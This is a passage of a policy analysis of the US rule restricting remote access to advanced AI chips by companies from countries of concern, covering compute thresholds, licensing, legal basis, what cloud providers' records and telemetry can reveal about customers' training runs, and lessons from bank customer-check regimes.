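- That person has "knowledge" that the chip is for a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing.
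- The computing is for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a country of concern.

"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the 2024 proposal, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to find out. Morrison Foerster say the control also covers software and technology associated with the chips, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer is headquartered. The data centre can be in any foreign country, so the rule covers Tencent's contract in Osaka even though Japan is a US ally. Johnson describes the rule as restricting sales to data centres in arms-embargoed countries, but BIS applies it to data centres "wherever located".

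Nvidia does not export chips when it sells them to a data centre in Virginia, and a transfer within a country counts only if that country is foreign. Section 744.24 therefore does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents those chips. The 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to report a large training run in Virginia, but would have imposed no requirement on Indosat in Jakarta. The 2026 rule requires Indosat to have a licence, but apparently not the provider in Virginia.

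The control also covers indirect access, so it applies even if one or more resellers stand between the data centre and the Chinese company. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The building belonged to YTL, a Malaysian group, and Speedmatrix is a subsidiary of Megaspeed. If YTL had checked only its own tenant, it would have found a Malaysian company with a parent in Singapore.

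US export rules normally exempt a foreign-made product if controlled US parts make up only a small share of its value, but Section 744.24 has no such exemption. Morrison Foerster calls it a "see-through" provision because a covered US chip still counts after a foreign manufacturer has built it into a server.

### When a data centre changes customers

A supplier has to judge a sale by what it knows at the time. If a Malaysian data centre buys 4,000 H100s for local banks and rents them to a Chinese company a year later, the supplier did nothing wrong. The duty then falls on the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies whether or not they took part in the original sale.

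BIS gave data centres that were already serving such customers 90 days from the rule's effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A pending application would not be enough. A data centre that continues without a licence after that will "face future export restrictions". Johnson writes that the 90 days also apply to pending chip sales, but BIS describes the period as applying to existing services. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions.

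### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760.

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. They need about 1.1 megawatts of power, and renting them for 90 days at $4 per chip-hour costs about $6.6 million. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. Indosat's racks hold 72 Blackwell chips each, so fewer than five racks would be enough. The number of chips needed to reach the threshold will keep falling as chips become faster, unless BIS raises the threshold.

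At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is slightly better than the 34% assumed earlier, 760 H100s perform

760 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second.

Over 90 days that comes to about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. The same chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26, the threshold in Executive Order 14110. The 330 B200s would take just as long, because they perform the same number of 16-bit operations per second. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double the speed, but reaching the threshold would still take more than five years.

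The threshold is far below what a developer needs to train a leading model. At 16 bits, 760 H100s have a theoretical peak of 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Biden's order applied to clusters with a capacity of 10^20, more than 130 times as much. BIS writes that the rule covers a level of computing power that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models, but the threshold fits running them better than training them. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs 13 H100s to hold it, so 760 H100s have room for 58 copies, enough for a substantial commercial service. A company could also use them to fine-tune a large model or train a medium-sized one.

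All the large contracts that journalists have described exceed the threshold. The figures below are based on the assumption that the Blackwell chips are B200s and that each of the 300 servers in Malaysia holds eight H100s.

| Customer and place | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University, through AWS | About 8 | 126,000 | 0.01 |
| Unnamed Chinese company, Malaysia | About 2,400 | 38 million | 3 |
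| INF Tech, Jakarta | About 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, Osaka | Up to 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 |

A low threshold makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a job. A developer needs about 38,000 H100s to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. To stay below the threshold everywhere, it would have to divide them among at least 50 unconnected installations, and chips in different installations could not constantly exchange results. But a low threshold also means that many ordinary customers need a licence. A Chinese carmaker that runs a voice assistant for European drivers on 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt is above the threshold, although it is not a frontier developer.

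### Linked data centres and several customers

The 12,000,000 TPP can be in one data centre or spread across "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster explain that data centres are linked if their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is under the threshold, but if the sites are linked, their combined 12.6 million TPP requires a licence.

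This definition works well for training, which can run across several sites only if fast connections link them. It works less well for inference, which a customer can spread over unconnected sites. A customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, put copies of its model on all of them, and direct its users to whichever copy was free. The customer would then have 7,000 H100s without any provider crossing the threshold. If one operator owned all ten sites and balanced traffic between them, the sites would probably count as linked.

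It is less clear how to count several customers in the same building. Suppose that 20 unrelated Chinese companies each rent 50 H100s in one data centre in Osaka, using 15.8 million TPP in total. BIS's summary refers to computing supplied to "companies", but its explanation of section 744.24 refers to access for "an entity". The data centre needs a licence if it has to add its customers together, but not if it can count them separately, because none of them comes near the threshold alone. Morrison Foerster identify the threshold and the method of adding up as key issues for the industry to raise in comments, and suggest that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing for customers from countries of concern separate from the rest.

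### Case-by-case review and the recommender exemption

BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, which makes renting advanced chips easier than buying them, at least on paper. The 2023 headquarters rule set a presumption of denial for a Chinese company's subsidiary that wanted to buy these chips abroad, but no such presumption applies if the subsidiary wants to rent them. Some members of Congress wanted to stop companies that can't buy a chip from renting it, and the rule does not guarantee that.

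Case-by-case review also lets BIS choose between monitoring Chinese developers and slowing them down. It could approve a contract on condition that the data centre report regularly on the customer's use, or it could refuse most applications and push the customers elsewhere. The rule does not specify which approach BIS will take.

No licence is needed for commercial recommender systems, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter a lot to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommending videos. The data centre would not need a licence under section 744.24 if ByteDance used all 36,000 of its planned Blackwell chips for recommendations, but it would need one if ByteDance used more than about 330 of them to train or run a chatbot. The chips can do either, so the exemption depends on the data centre being able to tell how its customer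 is using them.

### The five-country requirement

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. This requirement has no TPP threshold for the customer's use and applies even if every user is local. BIS says the five countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

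BIS has said little publicly about why it chose these five countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence and does not estimate how much diversion new licences would prevent compared with better enforcement of the old rules. The Megaspeed allegations and the large rental contracts in Southeast Asia give officials clear reason to worry about Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, but none of those cases involved Brazil.

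BIS also says it will look for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower status in the US export control system. It could put foreign companies that take part in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them.

Chips for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States do not need the five-country licence, as long as someone files reports about them. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. Section 744.24 still applies, so the American company would need a licence to rent 1,000 of its Malaysian H100s to a Chinese developer.

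#### Who files the reports

According to Morrison Foerster, whoever supplies the chips (the exporter, re-exporter or transferor) files the reports. The American company that receives the chips has to report only if it supplies chips to someone else. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are monthly.

The required contents of the reports are less clear, because BIS's summary of the rule mentions only "certain reporting requirements". A chip supplier can readily report who received its chips, how many and where, but it usually does not know who rents them afterwards. Unless the rule makes suppliers get that information from the recipients, the reports will help BIS count the chips in a country such as Malaysia but will not identify a Chinese company that uses them remotely from Shanghai.

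The monthly schedule still improves on the data centre authorisation of 2024, under which operators reported every six months. If a shipment in early December appears in a report at the end of the month, officials can compare the number of chips with the building's power supply while the servers are new. A similar comparison drew attention to Megaspeed.

### What companies have to disclose

Companies have to find out more about their customers than they have to tell BIS. BIS expects "robust due diligence" from data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories, which must find out whether anyone in a country of concern owns or controls any part of a customer, even through other companies. Whether the rule applies to a customer depends on where its headquarters or ultimate parent is, but this check must also cover minority shareholders. A 30% Chinese stake does not by itself make a Singapore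 start-up subject to section 744.24, but it is a reason to ask who controls the company.

| Duty | Who has it | What BIS receives |
|---|---|---|
| Checking customers' ownership | Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories | Nothing routinely |
| Licence under section 744.24 | The supplier, or later the data centre's owner or operator | An application before the supply begins |
| Five-country licence | The supplier | An application before the chips arrive or change hands |
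| Reports under the exemption for American recipients | The supplier | A report each month |

Applicants for an export licence must tell BIS who the parties are, what the items are and how they will be used. A provider applying to serve a Chinese developer would therefore give officials the developer's name and intended use before the developer had trained anything, which is earlier than many of the training reports in the 2024 proposal would have arrived. The application would not necessarily include the number of operations, the planned dates or the developer's precautions against theft, all of which the 2024 proposal would have required in those reports.

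Through licensing, BIS also learns only about customers that a provider still wants to serve. Suppose the Singapore subsidiary in the invented example asks to rent 4,000 H100s and the data centre finds its Chinese parent. BIS learns about the subsidiary's plans only if the data centre applies for a licence. If the data centre decides that an application is not worth the trouble and turns the subsidiary away, BIS hears nothing, and the subsidiary can try another data centre with a better cover story. A duty to report refused customers, like banks' duty to report suspicious transactions, would give BIS the subsidiary's name in both cases.

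### Does the rule rest on existing law?

For years BIS had held that supplying computing capacity is not an export. The rule avoids contradicting this position directly by regulating the chip. The company that put the chip in a Malaysian server received a controlled item, even though a customer in Shanghai who logs in to that server does not. BIS can therefore make the supply of the chip depend on what the data centre will use it for. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule does not entirely overturn the earlier position but leaves much less room to rely on it.

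The rule's legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act. The Act authorises the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, according to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS can also restrict the supply of controlled items for end uses it lists as threats to national security. US jurisdiction covers many chips made in Taiwan and elsewhere, because BIS applies its rules to some foreign products made with American technology. Morrison Foerster note that the new rule keeps the worldwide scope of this foreign-product provision for advanced computing.

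This seems a solid basis for new shipments, because a chip crosses a border, the supplier knows what the buyer will do with it, and Congress has let BIS restrict exports by end use. BIS has long restricted missile parts and chemicals in the same way.

The rule is harder to justify for chips that are already abroad. When a Malaysian data centre replaces a local customer with a Chinese one, nobody ships or sells any chips. BIS has to treat the change of customer as a transfer within Malaysia, relying on its definition of a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user. The data centre could object that it has always been the end user and that renting out computing has always been the end use.

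BIS's position could also have effects BIS probably does not want. The five-country requirement covers transfers within Malaysia too, so if every new customer counted as a new end user, a Malaysian data centre would need a licence to replace one local bank customer with another. BIS can avoid this by arguing that all ordinary renting is a single end use, and that supplying a large amount of computing to companies from countries of concern is a separate one, which section 744.24 now defines. This reading is reasonable, but it depends on BIS being free to decide how finely to divide end uses.

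An opponent might also cite the House's passage of the Remote Access Security Act, but this is weak evidence that BIS lacked the power the bill would give it. Legislators often write an agency's disputed powers into law to remove doubt. The bill would still settle the question for chips already abroad, where the rule is most open to challenge.

Many foreign data centres will comply whether or not a court would support BIS, because they need new chips every few years and BIS can refuse them those chips. For example, if a Malaysian company won a case over its 4,000 old H100s, it could still be refused replacements.

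### The dispute over past deployments

BIS also commented in the rule on the legal status of data centres that had let companies from countries of concern use their chips remotely before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these comments "significant but contestable". Suppliers and operators could face penalties for contracts they believed were lawful if the earlier deployments needed a licence; otherwise, they only have to comply from now on.

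The disagreement is probably about what "for" means. BIS describes its existing rules as requiring a licence to supply advanced chips "for" entities whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a country of concern, and its guidance of 31 May uses the same word (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Suppose that in 2025 a supplier sold 4,000 H100s to a Malaysian data centre company, knowing that a Chinese company had already reserved all of them. BIS could argue that the chips were for the Chinese company, even though the Malaysian company owned them. The supplier would answer that it had sold them to the Malaysian company and that the Chinese company only bought a service.

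The supplier has the better argument in most cases. Wiley's lawyers read the earlier controls as allowing remote access of this kind. In 2023 BIS asked for ideas on how to regulate IaaS customers, which suggests that it did not think its controls already covered them, and in its May 2026 guidance it did not tell genuine data centre operators to stop. BIS has a stronger case where a Chinese company chose the chips, paid for them in advance and used a local firm as a buyer in name only.

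The 90-day period does not fit easily with a claim that the old contracts were illegal. BIS is letting existing services continue until February, and the consequence it names for missing the deadline is future export restrictions. If it were sure the operators had been breaking the law, it might have ordered them to stop and threatened fines. But the 90 days are not an amnesty. A company that applies for a licence has to tell BIS about a contract that BIS may regard as a past violation, so some operators may prefer to end the service quietly. BIS would then learn less about who had been renting the chips.

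### Who wrote the rule, and what has happened since

BIS took the unusual step of saying in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote the rule and that BIS acted at their direction. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

BIS issued the rule under its own authority, so the other departments' role in drafting it does not obviously make it less binding. But that role could make the rule harder to apply, because BIS has to use definitions that officials elsewhere wrote when it decides on licences and answers questions about linked data centres and buildings shared by several customers. The press release does not state why the other departments took over or whether BIS disagreed with them.

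The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before existing services need licences. BIS does not appear to have amended section 744.24 or published detailed guidance on it since the rule took effect. Operators may therefore have to apply for licences or end their contracts before they know whether BIS will change how it counts TPP.

BIS has also used the Entity List against particular companies. Faisal (2026), in *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*, reports that the companies BIS listed on 23 November were in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, four of the five countries in the new licence requirement. BIS listed both Speedmatrix and its parent, Megaspeed, by name. A separate rule would have extended some Entity List restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027.

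## What can a provider's records reveal about a model?

A cloud provider knows almost exactly how much computing it has sold, but its knowledge of the buyer is only as good as its checks. It can often work out from the machines' behaviour whether a customer is training a model or running one, though it normally can't tell what the model is for or what it can do. The assumption behind US rules on rented chips, that a provider can find out who its customers are and what they do with its machines, is therefore only partly true.

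Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six companies in the business. For each kind of data, they asked whether providers already collect it and how easily a customer could falsify it.

| Kind of record | Examples | Do providers have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
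| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Group of linked machines | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, usually at a cost in speed |
| Single machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, usually at a cost in speed |
| Content | Code, training data, settings of the training run | No | The provider does not see it |

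Billing data are the most reliable because the provider's own systems count the chips, whereas a customer types in its own name.

### Account records and hidden owners

Heim and colleagues list names, payment details, identity documents, tax numbers, time zones and device language settings among the customer information that providers collect. Providers use this information to send bills and catch fraud. A stolen credit card or forged passport often creates contradictions in the records that a careful check can find.

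The Singapore subsidiary in the invented example is a real company with genuine papers and a real bank account, and everything on its application may be true. Finding out who ultimately owns it requires the share register of its parent company, or of that company's own parent. If either is registered in a place that does not publish its registers, the provider has to ask the customer and decide whether to believe the answer.

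Technical clues are limited evidence of where a customer's team is based. Singapore, Malaysia and China all keep the same time, so working hours do not distinguish a team in Shanghai from one in Singapore. Device language is also weak evidence, because many people in Singapore set their devices to Chinese. A login from a Shanghai internet address is a better clue, but an ordinary Singapore firm may have contractors there, and the address shows only where the connection appears to start.

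Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers follow the example of banks, which investigate their riskiest customers in more depth and sometimes commission intelligence reports on the people behind them. Providers could do this because few customers rent thousands of chips. The documents that customers submit may become harder to trust. In 2024, the operators of some websites already claimed to generate convincing photographs of fake identity cards, and Heim and colleagues expect that company documents could be faked too.

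If nobody traces the ultimate parent at the start, officials are unlikely to recover its name later from usage data, however detailed.

### What one invoice shows

Suppose the subsidiary rents its 4,000 H100s for 60 days instead of 90, and a government obtains the invoice. It lists the type of chip, the number, the data centre and the dates, which give

4,000 chips × 60 days × 24 hours = 5.76 million chip-hours.

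Multiplying by the chip's peak speed gives the most work that the chips could have done:

5.76 million × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations.

If the chips reached between 20% and 50% of their peak, the true total is between 0.4 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^25 operations, so the customer cannot have trained a model with 10^26 operations under this contract. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) reports that training Meta's Llama 3 405B took 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about 21 million chip-hours. The invoice covers a little over a quarter of those chip-hours.

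This calculation uses the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, but an invoice does not show which number format the customer used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives speeds for an older Nvidia chip, the A100, that range from 19.5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion on 8-bit ones. An official who wants a safe upper limit should assume a fast format. With 8-bit numbers, the limit for the H100s doubles to about 4 × 10^25, less than half of 10^26.

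The amount of computation behind the invoice could be close to zero, because customers pay for reserved chips even if they don't use them. The invoice also does not show what the chips were used for. The bill would be the same if the customer had run about 300 copies of a finished trillion-parameter model instead of training one. If the customer fine-tuned a model that someone else had trained, the invoice leaves out the computation used for the earlier training.

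Other clues in the records include the type of links between the machines and the amount of data that enters and leaves the data centre, which providers often meter. A customer that orders 4,000 closely linked chips and exchanges little data with the internet is more likely to be training a model than running a chatbot. For the US remote access rule, the invoice is enough to establish the quantity of chips, whatever the customer does with them.

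### What the machines' behaviour adds

Providers monitor their machines constantly, since one faulty connection can slow a job that costs millions of dollars. They can also use these measurements to get some idea of what the customer is doing. In training, thousands of chips stay busy for weeks and exchange results in a regular pattern. When a company runs a finished model for the public, the load rises and falls with the number of users, and their questions and the model's answers cross the internet all day.

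Network traffic can show how many jobs a customer is running. Jiang and colleagues, from Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, built a system that records which chips send data to each other, when, and how much, without reading the data. Chips that exchange data belong to the same job. From one minute of traffic among 2,880 chips, the system identified 19 separate training jobs, and the researchers checked the result with the teams running them. On five jobs of 1,024 chips each, it also determined how the developers had divided the work among the chips. Huawei Cloud uses the system to find slow connections, not for regulatory purposes.

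This supplies some of the information missing from the invoice. If all 4,000 chips form a single group for 60 days, the customer is running one large job, whereas twelve groups would mean twelve smaller jobs, none of which can account for all 2 × 10^25 operations. Without such analysis, Jiang and colleagues write, the provider sees only which machines each customer has rented. But they tested the system on a platform meant for training, so the test did not cover whether it can distinguish training from other jobs.

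### Can a provider tell training from inference?

Training a model and using it to produce answers differ physically. Producing an answer requires only a forward pass, a single run of calculations from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the parameters. During training in a large cluster, the chips calculate and then pause together to exchange results, roughly once a second.

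Three papers try to recognise these patterns from measurements taken at different distances from the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a sensor clamped around one chip's power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a meter on the power supply to a whole data centre could detect. The table gives their main results, excluding the hardest cases of deliberate disguise.

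| Study | What it measured | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from the chip, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, with up to eight chips per run | 98.2% accuracy; false alarms on 3% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the chip's power cables | 930 five-second recordings of one H200, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
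| Kimpson and colleagues | Power draw of a whole data centre | Simulation only | At least 96% of training runs detected; false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods |

These results are good, but the tests were small. The largest real set-up had eight chips, compared with thousands in a large training run, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. Earlier classifiers had reached 95% accuracy in sorting AI jobs, but Heim and colleagues doubted such figures would hold in a commercial cloud, where hardware and software vary much more. They thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

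Even a low error rate can make most flags wrong when few jobs are training runs. Suppose a provider is running 1,000 jobs, ten of which are training runs. If Rahman and Tajdari's rates held, the classifier would flag all ten, but also about 30 of the other 990, so three out of four flags would be wrong. The provider can reduce false alarms by checking only customers with thousands of chips. A meter on the whole data centre has a similar problem, since a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period means about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine readings over many hours, which in their simulation cuts false alarms to roughly one day in a thousand.

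The method also detects a rhythm associated with training, not the training itself. A company that runs a finished model over millions of documents overnight may produce a similar rhythm, and so may a chip's own power management. A government could reasonably treat an alarm as a reason to question the customer, but not as proof that the customer was training a model.

#### Disguised jobs and untrusted readings

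Some customers will try to disguise training as other work. Rahman and Tajdari detected only 43% to 87% of the hardest disguised jobs when they had not trained their classifier on that type of disguise. They detected at least 98% when a job used several chips. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four types of disguise and detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of them. For the other, they detected 48% to 88% until they added a rule that raised the rate to at least 98%.

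Disguising a training run takes extra computing time, however, and that time shows up in billing data. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. The most successful one in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation escaped notice in 13% of day-long runs, but when they tried it on a small real model, it took 93% more computing to reach the same result. At that rate, the subsidiary's 60-day job would last about 116 days, and the provider would bill it for all of them.

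All of this depends on who controls the measurements. A cloud customer usually controls its own software but not the hardware underneath, so the provider has some reason to trust its own readings. The provider has fewer readings when it rents out "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which the customer installs all the software. If the provider itself is under suspicion, as Megaspeed was, officials cannot rely on numbers that pass through its computers and would need their own sealed meter.

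Invoices are a much better measure of how much computing a customer used than power readings, even when the meter is trustworthy. In separate work on power draw, Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy used per operation varies widely. In the worst case for A100s, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the chips could do in the declared number format. Extra checks, such as rerunning the declared work under observation, reduced that figure to about 6%.

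#### Reinforcement learning

Many developers now use reinforcement learning to improve a model after its main training run. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer updates the parameters so that good attempts become more likely. Making the attempts is inference, although its purpose is training.

Suppose 3,000 of the subsidiary's 4,000 chips generate attempts while the other 1,000 update the model. A classifier that is applied to each chip separately will correctly label the 3,000 as running inference. But a government that counted only the updates towards a training threshold would miss most of the job's computation. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings of training did not include reinforcement learning, so their 97% accuracy may not apply here.

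Number formats do not reliably distinguish training from inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large language models with 8-bit numbers, although people sometimes assume that training needs more precise numbers than inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that as training and inference converge, the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for rules. That would have weakened the 2024 US proposal, which covered only training, more than it weakens the remote access rule.

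### When each company sees only a part

A provider's figures cover only the chips it rents out itself, so hidden ownership can obscure how much computing a parent organisation has access to, as well as who the parent is. Suppose four customers with the same parent each rent 4,000 H100s for 60 days, each from a different provider. Every provider correctly reports an upper limit of 2 × 10^25 operations, but none knows that the parent has access to as much as 8 × 10^25. Finding that total would require all four records and tracing the owner of each customer.

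*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a cloud provider's separate customers may all be working for a single actor. That is sensible for someone checking compliance with a treaty, but a commercial provider that assumed it would have to suspect every customer. Heim and colleagues propose a milder approach, in which providers would record how fast a customer is computing as well as how much it has computed in total, so that they would still notice a very large but short job. They also note that few companies have enough chips for the largest training runs, which makes it more practical for those companies to exchange information.

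A cloud provider's records are also incomplete when a customer buys through a reseller, because the reseller has the customer's name while the provider has the usage logs. Neither company can write a complete report unless a contract or law requires them to combine their records.

Landlords that rent out only space and electricity know even less. They can estimate the number of chips from the power consumption but cannot identify anyone using them. A landlord could in principle detect the rhythm of a training run, since Kimpson and colleagues' method works on the power supply to a whole building. But the method needs at least two meter readings a second, so a meter that records one every half-hour is 3,600 times too slow.

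Some developers own their data centres, so no outside provider keeps independent records. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protection in these cases.

### Code, data and the model itself

The customer's code, training data and finished model would reveal much more, but according to Heim and colleagues, providers do not look at customer data without permission unless they have to keep the system running or the law compels them. In the basic form of rental, the customer also fully controls the machines. *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads* (2025) describes customers and providers as operating "in the dark".

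Even full access might not reveal a model's purpose. The code for a model that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs could look much the same for a traffic authority as for an artillery unit. If a military adopts a commercial model later, as in many of the Chinese requests that McFaul and Bresnick collected, the provider that hosted the training may have had no military customer to record.

Dangerous capabilities are even harder to identify from a provider's records. To find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, someone has to run and test it. The developer or an outside tester with access to the model can do this. A provider that stores the parameters has a very large file of numbers, and cannot tell from it what the model can do.

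Confidential computing may offer a partial solution. Some chips, including the H100, can run a job in a protected area that the provider cannot see inside, and can certify some facts about the job. A customer could use this to prove that it ran a particular safety test without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use. Because the provider cannot see inside the protected area, the technology will help officials only if they can require the customer to supply the proof.

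### How could a provider verify that a job is a recommender system?

The remote access rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so a provider may need to distinguish them from other models. It can begin with a written declaration from the customer and check whether it is plausible, for example whether the customer has an app with enough users to need so many chips, and whether the load follows those users' daily activity. Patterns of hardware use may also differ, because many recommender systems keep enormous tables of users and products in memory and do relatively little arithmetic on each entry. This difference is less dependable for newer recommenders, which borrow designs from language models. Recommenders also need regular training, so telling training from inference is not enough to identify them.

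None of the experiments described so far was designed to recognise a recommender. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the closest approach. Kimpson recorded the current that an H200 drew during permitted work and used a monitor that raised an alarm when later readings looked different. In a day of test recordings, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A provider could try the same method with recordings of a genuine recommender.

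This monitoring would be much harder in a commercial data centre. Kimpson used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters. When the reference recordings left out idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Engineers often change commercial recommenders, so the provider would have to keep making new recordings to avoid similar false alarms. It would also have to be sure that each recording contained only permitted work, because otherwise the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

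An audit is probably more workable. The customer would declare the job, keep the exempt chips separate from any others it rents, and let an independent auditor examine the code from time to time. The provider's operating data would help the auditor decide when to look. Most customers have little reason to show anyone their code, but wanting the exemption would give them one.

### Which questions can a government answer?

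In the table below, "ordinary records" are the account and billing data that providers already keep. "Technical monitoring" means analysing power, network or chip data.

| Question | Ordinary records | Technical monitoring | Developer or intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed the contract? | Yes, if the provider checked the documents | No help | Needed only if the documents are false |
| Who ultimately controls the customer? | Only if someone traced the owners | No help | Often needed |
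| How much computing did the customer use? | An upper limit for one provider | A closer estimate | Needed if the customer may have other suppliers under other names |
| Where are the chips? | Yes, if the provider is honest | Power readings can support or contradict the provider | Needed if the provider is a suspect |
| Where are the people using them? | Internet addresses give a clue | Little help | Needed for a firm answer |
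| Is it training or inference? | The size of the order and the links between chips give a hint | Usually, but less reliably for disguised jobs and reinforcement learning | The developer can settle it by showing its code |
| Is it an exempt recommender system? | Only the customer's declaration | Can raise doubts | Needs an audit of the code |
| Is the model for military use? | Only if the customer is openly military | No | Yes |
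| Does the model have a dangerous capability? | No | No | Yes, by testing the model |

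## Do customer checks work, and what do they cost?

Banks have checked their customers and reported suspicious ones to governments for decades, and the cloud proposals follow their example. Investigators often use the banks' reports, but most reports lead to no visible action, and nobody has shown that the system greatly reduces crime.

### What banks' reports have achieved

An American bank must verify its customers and file a suspicious activity report when a transaction of $5,000 or more looks criminal. Banks send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which keeps them in a database that investigators can search. FinCEN received 4.6 million of them in fiscal year 2023, or about 12,600 a day.

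It is hard to measure how many of these reports investigators use. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018. They had filed about 640,000 reports the year before, and at the banks that kept count, a median of 4% led to an inquiry from law enforcement. That figure understates use, because investigators can read a report without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated in 2020 that 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The two findings are compatible, since most investigators may search the database of reports even if most reports never matter to a case.

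The 19 banks spent about $2.4 billion a year on these duties, or $3,750 per report. If 4% of the reports led to an inquiry, the cost per inquiry was about $94,000. Both figures overstate the cost of reporting alone, because the spending also covered customer checks and sanctions screening. GAO examined 11 banks and estimated their costs at 0.4% to 2.4% of operating expenses.

*Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) estimates that the worldwide system deprives criminals of less than 0.1% of their proceeds. The estimate relies on rough guesses about how much criminals earn, and it leaves out crimes that people never attempt because they can't easily hide the money. Even so, it is a poor result for such an expensive system.

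There is better evidence on whether companies carry out the checks properly. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all, even though international standards already required the checks. These results suggest that cloud providers will comply unevenly with a rule to identify owners unless someone tests them, perhaps with similar undercover requests.

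### Which lessons carry over to cloud providers?

Cloud providers would probably over-report, as banks do. The economist Takáts (2011) modelled a bank that faces a large fine for missing a criminal transaction but no penalty for a needless report. The bank protects itself by reporting almost everything, so the government can no longer tell which reports matter. Suppose ten foreign customers in a year are training models that officials care about. If providers file 20 reports that include all ten, half of the reports are useful, but if they file 1,000 to protect themselves, only one in a hundred is. The 2024 proposal encouraged over-reporting by asking for reports on transactions that "could result" in training a large model.

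Banks also tend to drop whole groups of customers, such as money transfer firms, when checking each customer costs more than the business is worth. A cloud provider may do the same with Chinese customers, including those it can legally serve.

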